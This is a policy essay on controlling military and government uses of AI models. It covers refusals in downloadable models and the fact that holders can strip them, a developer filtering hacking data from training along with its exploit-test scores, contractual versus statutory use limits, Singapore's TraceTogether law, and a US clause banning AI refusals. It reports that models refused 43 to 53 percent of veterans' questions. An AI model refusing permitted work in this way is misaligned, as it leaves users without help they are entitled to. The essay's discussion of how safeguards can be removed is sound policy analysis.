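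Days later, Meta made an exception for US agencies working on defence and national security, and for contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Palantir. Meta could amend its terms and announce the change in a blog post, but it had almost no way to stop the Chinese project, which had breached them. It could not recall the file, and a lawsuit against researchers at a Chinese military academy would have had little practical effect.

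Meta's licence now allowed American soldiers to use its models, but the models could not tell one army from another. Meta released Llama 4 after making this exception, yet training still led the two versions that FitzGerald and colleagues tested to refuse 43 and 53 percent of the US veterans' questions.

Refusals offer less protection against a determined user of a downloadable model, because people who hold a copy can weaken or remove them. Refusals then mainly affect users who lack the skill to do this or choose not to. They may still prevent some casual misuse, but an army can hire people with that skill.

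### Removing the ability instead

Moonshot, a Chinese developer, removed cyberattack material from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro to make the model less able to do harm, whatever the user asks. This was partly a response to a weakness in the previous model, Kimi K3. British and American government testers found that K3's safeguards did not block offensive cyber work, according to The Decoder. Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro in its own apps in October 2026 and planned to offer it for download by 4 November.

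Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that nobody set out to teach the model to hack. The ability grew as Moonshot gave the model more training, partly because general programming data included security material and some practice tasks involved security. Moonshot removed both, kept the ordinary programming tasks, and compared the released model with a version trained on the full data. Each had up to three attempts to exploit real, recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel.

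| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, full training data | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

The scores come from Moonshot's own test (also reported in Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Removing the examples doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent. But it undid only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3, and the released model could still exploit about four in five flaws. A model that is good at programming in general can probably work out much of what the missing examples would have taught it.

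Moonshot's stated aim was to keep a freely available model from extending what AI can do in hacking, which is more modest than preventing attacks. It said that Kimi K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. The removal may have been enough to meet that aim, but an attacker who could not previously use those closed models still gained a capable tool.

Removing knowledge from a downloadable model has an important advantage over relying on refusals, because it leaves no hidden ability to unlock. In October 2026 UK AISI reported that filtering the training data of downloadable protein models was an effective and selective safeguard, but would not necessarily survive fine-tuning, which means further training on new data. The filter still makes misuse more expensive, because a user would have to find suitable data and pay for that training.

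A missing ability, like a refusal, affects every user. Moonshot argues that open models help defenders, such as teams that check old software for flaws, but those teams also received the weaker model. A supplier could sell the full version to customers it has vetted, but it would then rely on them to use it only for the agreed purpose.

The method suits skills that few legitimate users need, such as making a nerve agent. It is of little use for the everyday tasks behind surveillance and targeting, because legitimate users need those too. For example, a model that could not translate intercepted calls would be no help to a team looking for a hostage.

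## Limits set by law instead of contract

A model cannot enforce a ban on translating for surveillance or targeting if it cannot detect what a translation will be used for. In the United States, suppliers and the Pentagon have mostly tried to set such limits in contracts. Procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman thinks Congress and the courts should set them instead.

### The case against "regulation by contract"

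Tillipman calls the American arrangement "regulation by contract". She objects first that a contract binds only the parties who sign it. The limits in OpenAI's contract, for example, do not cover Google's models on the same classified networks. A statute against a type of surveillance would apply to an agency no matter whose software it bought.

The parties can also change a contract without any public process. Public pressure led OpenAI and the Pentagon to tighten their surveillance terms in March 2026, and Sam Altman announced the new wording in a memo he posted on X. But the parties could loosen those terms later without telling anyone.

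Enforcement usually comes after the forbidden use, and even withdrawing the product might not stop that use. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that if Anthropic told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would use "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was available.

She concedes that technical controls such as OpenAI's may prevent a forbidden use when someone attempts it, which contract terms cannot do. But she doubts that the Pentagon would tolerate a control that blocked a use it considered lawful.

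The main argument for contracts is speed. OpenAI and the Pentagon added their surveillance clause within three days of announcing the deal, while Congress has spent months on a defence bill with rules for autonomous weapons. Contracts can also prohibit what the law allows. For example, when the government buys personal data from brokers, a supplier's terms may be the only limit on analysing that data with AI.

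A foreign supplier's terms may be some people's only protection. Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank cannot vote for the Israeli parliament, but Microsoft's ban on mass surveillance applied to recordings of their calls. Such cases are a good reason to keep contractual limits where no adequate law exists, but they do not resolve Tillipman's objection that these limits can disappear as easily as they appeared, as Google's promises on weapons and surveillance did.

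### Singapore's promise about TraceTogether

Singapore first promised to limit the use of its contact-tracing data and later passed a law about it, so the two can be compared. The government launched the TraceTogether app in March 2020 to find people who had been near someone with COVID-19. The app used Bluetooth to record which other users' devices came close, but not where. It kept the encrypted record on the user's phone for 25 days.

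On 8 June 2020 Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister responsible, said that TraceTogether data would serve "purely for contact tracing, period". Must Share News' *Police Asked For TraceTogether Data To Solve Punggol Field Murder* (2021) reports that police had already obtained such data in May, while investigating the fatal stabbing of a jogger. The data did not help them, because the suspect had not installed the app.

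On 4 January 2021, the government disclosed in Parliament that the Criminal Procedure Code (CPC) let police obtain any data for criminal investigations, including TraceTogether's (Tan, 2021, *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used*). The next day, Balakrishnan told Parliament, "Frankly, I had not thought of the CPC when I spoke earlier" (Balakrishnan, 2021, *Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data*). By then, 78 percent of residents were taking part in TraceTogether.

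This was an override because the code ranked above the minister's promise, although no supplier was involved. The opposition politician Sylvia Lim asked why nobody in government had corrected the assurances for months (Lim (2021), in *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill*).

In a digital ministry statement on 8 January, MDDI's *Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions* (2021), the government acknowledged its error and promised legislation. Parliament passed the law on 2 February. Under the Parliament of Singapore's *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill* (2021), public agencies could use personally identifying data only for contact tracing, except that police could demand it for seven categories of serious offence, including terrorism, kidnapping, rape and causing death. Anyone who received an order outside those categories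 could refuse it.

The bill had several features that the minister's promise had lacked:

- The limits applied despite any other written law, including the Criminal Procedure Code.
- An official or contractor who misused the data could face two years in prison and a fine of 20,000 Singapore dollars, four times the previous maximum.
- Ministers could not add offences to the list by order, so any extension had to go through Parliament.
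- Once the minister decided that the pandemic no longer required the system, its administrator had to stop collecting data and delete what it held.

### Did the law hold the limit or ratify the drift?

The law formalised the drift from the promise of June 2020 by permitting police access that the minister had ruled out. The opposition Progress Singapore Party voted against it and urged the government to "keep to its original promise" (Fan (2021), in *'Trust was broken', PSP opposes TraceTogether Bill*). Bloomberg's *Singapore Passes Law to Use Covid Tracing for Criminal Probes* (2021) likewise described the law as formalising controversial powers. Lim noted that Australia had barred its police from contact-tracing data, so a complete ban was possible.

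But the police's legal powers had always been wider than the promise. Before February 2021 they could demand the data for any criminal investigation, so the law took away most of that power.

The new limit appears to have held. Shanmugam told Parliament in April 2022 that police had made no requests for the data since the murder case (*Written Reply to Parliamentary Question on Use of TraceTogether Data*). According to MDDI's *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry* (2024), the government had deleted the contact-tracing data by 1 February 2024, except for the data from the murder case. Police will keep that data indefinitely in case someone challenges the conviction or sentence.

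The absence of requests is weak evidence on its own. Police had asked for the data only once in the ten months before the law, so they might not have asked again anyway, and the figures come from the government. The government's refusal to widen the list is stronger evidence. Some members of Parliament wanted to add molestation and crimes against vulnerable people. Tan (2021), in *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill*, agreed that the data would help solve such crimes, but kept them off the list because they were less serious than the seven categories on it.

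Lim also pointed out that one category covered serious sexual assault "such as" rape, which left room for other offences, and she did not want the investigator alone to decide what qualified. Tan replied that the category covered only rape and sexual assault by penetration. He said the police's Criminal Investigation Department would have to approve every request, and the agencies holding the data could not release it for other offences. Government bodies would carry out all of these checks, although a court would see any data that prosecutors used at a trial.

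TraceTogether was also an easy case for a purpose limit, because the data had one obvious use, the government held it, and the need for it ended with the pandemic. A defence ministry's translation model is a harder case because it has many legitimate uses and no natural end date.

### Purpose limitation in European law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies a similar rule, called purpose limitation, to personal data in general. Organisations must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not process it further in ways incompatible with those purposes. To judge whether a new purpose is compatible, an organisation has to consider how closely the new and old purposes are related, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data is, how the change could affect the people concerned, and what safeguards exist.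 A hospital that collected addresses for appointment letters could probably use them to warn patients about a faulty implant, but it could not sell them to an insurer on the same basis.

Purpose limitation regulates the reason for a use, which a classifier usually cannot detect. A data protection authority can require an organisation to explain itself and produce documents, and it can fine a company up to 4 percent of its worldwide turnover. It needs neither a contract with the company nor the customer's permission to do either.

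The exceptions matter most for governments. An organisation may use data for an incompatible purpose if the person consents, or if EU or national law allows it as a necessary and proportionate measure for aims such as national security, defence or fighting crime. A separate directive lets police forces reuse data for another policing purpose if the law authorises it and the use is necessary and proportionate. Lawmakers can therefore widen a use openly, as they did in 2013 when they gave police access to asylum seekers' fingerprints in Eurodac for investigating terrorism and other serious crimes.

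The GDPR does not cover activities outside the scope of EU law, and the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. But suppliers are not always exempt when their government customers are. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that EU law applies when a government orders telecom companies to pass customers' data to its intelligence agencies in bulk. A cloud company may likewise have duties in Europe that an intelligence agency using its servers does not.

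The EU's AI Act of 2024 does not apply to AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". According to the act's preamble, a military system comes under the rules if it is later used for policing or humanitarian work. A supplier that sells a product for both civilian and military purposes also has to comply, but an army's military use of that product remains exempt.

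The act therefore applies when use of an AI system spreads from an army to a police force, but not when it spreads from translation to targeting within an army. If a European defence ministry started to choose targets with a model it had bought for translation, only national law, the law of armed conflict and the supplier's contract could restrict that use.

### The US rule against refusals, and its withdrawal

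GSA, the government's central purchasing agency, tried in March 2026 to stop suppliers from imposing their own limits on federal agencies. Under its draft contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), an AI system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of a supplier's discretionary policies. GSA added that suppliers would not have to retrain a model or alter its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A supplier would presumably have had to switch off a separate filter that blocked an agency's request. But if the refusal came from the model's training, the draft prohibited the refusal without requiring the supplier to remove its cause.

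The draft would also have made forbidden uses harder to detect. It required "eyes off" handling, meaning the supplier's employees could read prompts and answers only when strictly necessary to provide the service or respond to an incident. This is a sensible way to protect tax or medical records, but it would have prevented the supplier from routinely checking prompts against its use policy.

In June, GSA removed the ban on refusals and the licence for "any lawful Government purpose". Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) explain in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* that the new licence covered only the purposes and scope of work in the contract or order. It so worked like a permitted-use category, although an agency can write a broad scope of work. The revised clause kept strict limits on human access to government data.

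The final clause took effect on 19 October. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes many changes from the June draft but does not mention the ban on refusals returning. The government may now suspend its use of a model at any time, and the supplier has seven days to report a material change that weakens the model's safety guardrails. The clause still overrides conflicting supplier policies and terms of service, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert by the law firm Wiley.

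GSA also added a definition of "government usage context", which covers records that exist because the government used a model and that reveal how the government works or allow inferences about its nonpublic activities. A spy could learn a lot from such records, so GSA has a security reason to protect them. But Microsoft used its own business records to investigate Unit 8200, and the new definition might cover similar records of an American agency's use. If suppliers may use those records only to perform the contract, a comparable investigation would be much harder.

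GSA issued the clause as a "class deviation", a policy it can apply before formal rulemaking and can also rescind, so the clause is less durable than a statute. GSA's retreat did not cancel Pete Hegseth's order to put "any lawful use" language into the Pentagon's own AI contracts.

### What Congress has proposed for the Pentagon

On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets defence policy. The draft requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The phrase already appears in the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which does not clearly define it, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

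The committee made the phrase more specific. People would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control, and the system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The Pentagon would have to log failures and near misses, and it could not use AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The text largely follows a bill by the Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the committee's Republican majority accepted. It also includes parts of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly, who wanted humans to keep authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*).

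These rules would bind the Pentagon whichever company's model it used, and the Pentagon could not repeal them by rewriting its directive. The record-keeping rule could also help with downstream use, because an inspector with access to the targeting records could check whether a machine translation contributed to the choice of a target.

The draft still allows autonomous weapons. The committee largely endorsed them and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. It also made the Pentagon's operational testing office responsible for checking these systems, but the Pentagon's budget request proposed cutting that office's funding by two-thirds, which could leave it with too few staff to examine the records.

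The draft is less specific about domestic surveillance than the rival proposals from Democratic senators, including Adam Schiff, Elissa Slotkin and Kelly. This gap matters because AI weakens a practical limit on surveillance. Elly Rostoum, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), gives the example of a rare linguist who understands all 22 Arabic dialects. An intelligence agency has to save such a person for its most important targets, but it could use a model on every call it collects. The same law would then permit far more surveillance in practice.

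The full House had passed its own version of the defence bill by mid-October, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026). A week later, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* called for robust limits in the final text. The Senate committee's rules will become law only if both chambers agree on them and either the president signs the bill or Congress overrides a veto.

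### Who should decide?

Anthropic wanted to be able to forbid two uses of its model even where they were legal. A supplier knows its model's weaknesses best and can refuse to take part in something it considers wrong. Rostoum contrasts this freedom to refuse with China, where the law requires companies to support the state's objectives. The strongest objection, made by the Pentagon, is that an unelected company would gain a veto over military decisions. The company may also change its limits as its commercial interests change.

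The Pentagon argues that an elected government should decide, within the law, because voters can remove a president. But under "any lawful use", the same officials choose how to use the AI, interpret the law and often classify the result, so voters may never hear about it. The Singapore case shows how far a minister's public assurances can differ from the police's legal powers, even without intent to deceive.

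Tillipman would have Congress make the main decisions and courts apply its laws. A legislature can set one rule for all suppliers after a public debate, and can require the agency to keep evidence. But legislatures depend on the executive for information, and the Brennan Center notes that even basic facts about the Pentagon's AI systems are often hidden from Congress. Legislators may therefore write rules for systems they do not understand, or leave key terms such as "appropriate" for the Pentagon to interpret. A majority can also vote to widen a permitted use, as the EU did with Eurodac.

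Courts are more independent of the agency, but they can act only when someone brings a case. In 2013 the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to foreign-intelligence surveillance because the plaintiffs could not show that the government had intercepted their communications or certainly would. A person whose translated phone call ends up in a target file is even less likely to find out in time to sue. Suppliers can sue more easily, but the judges in Anthropic's two cases had to decide whether the government could punish or exclude the company, not whether the military should use AI for surveillance or autonomous weapons.
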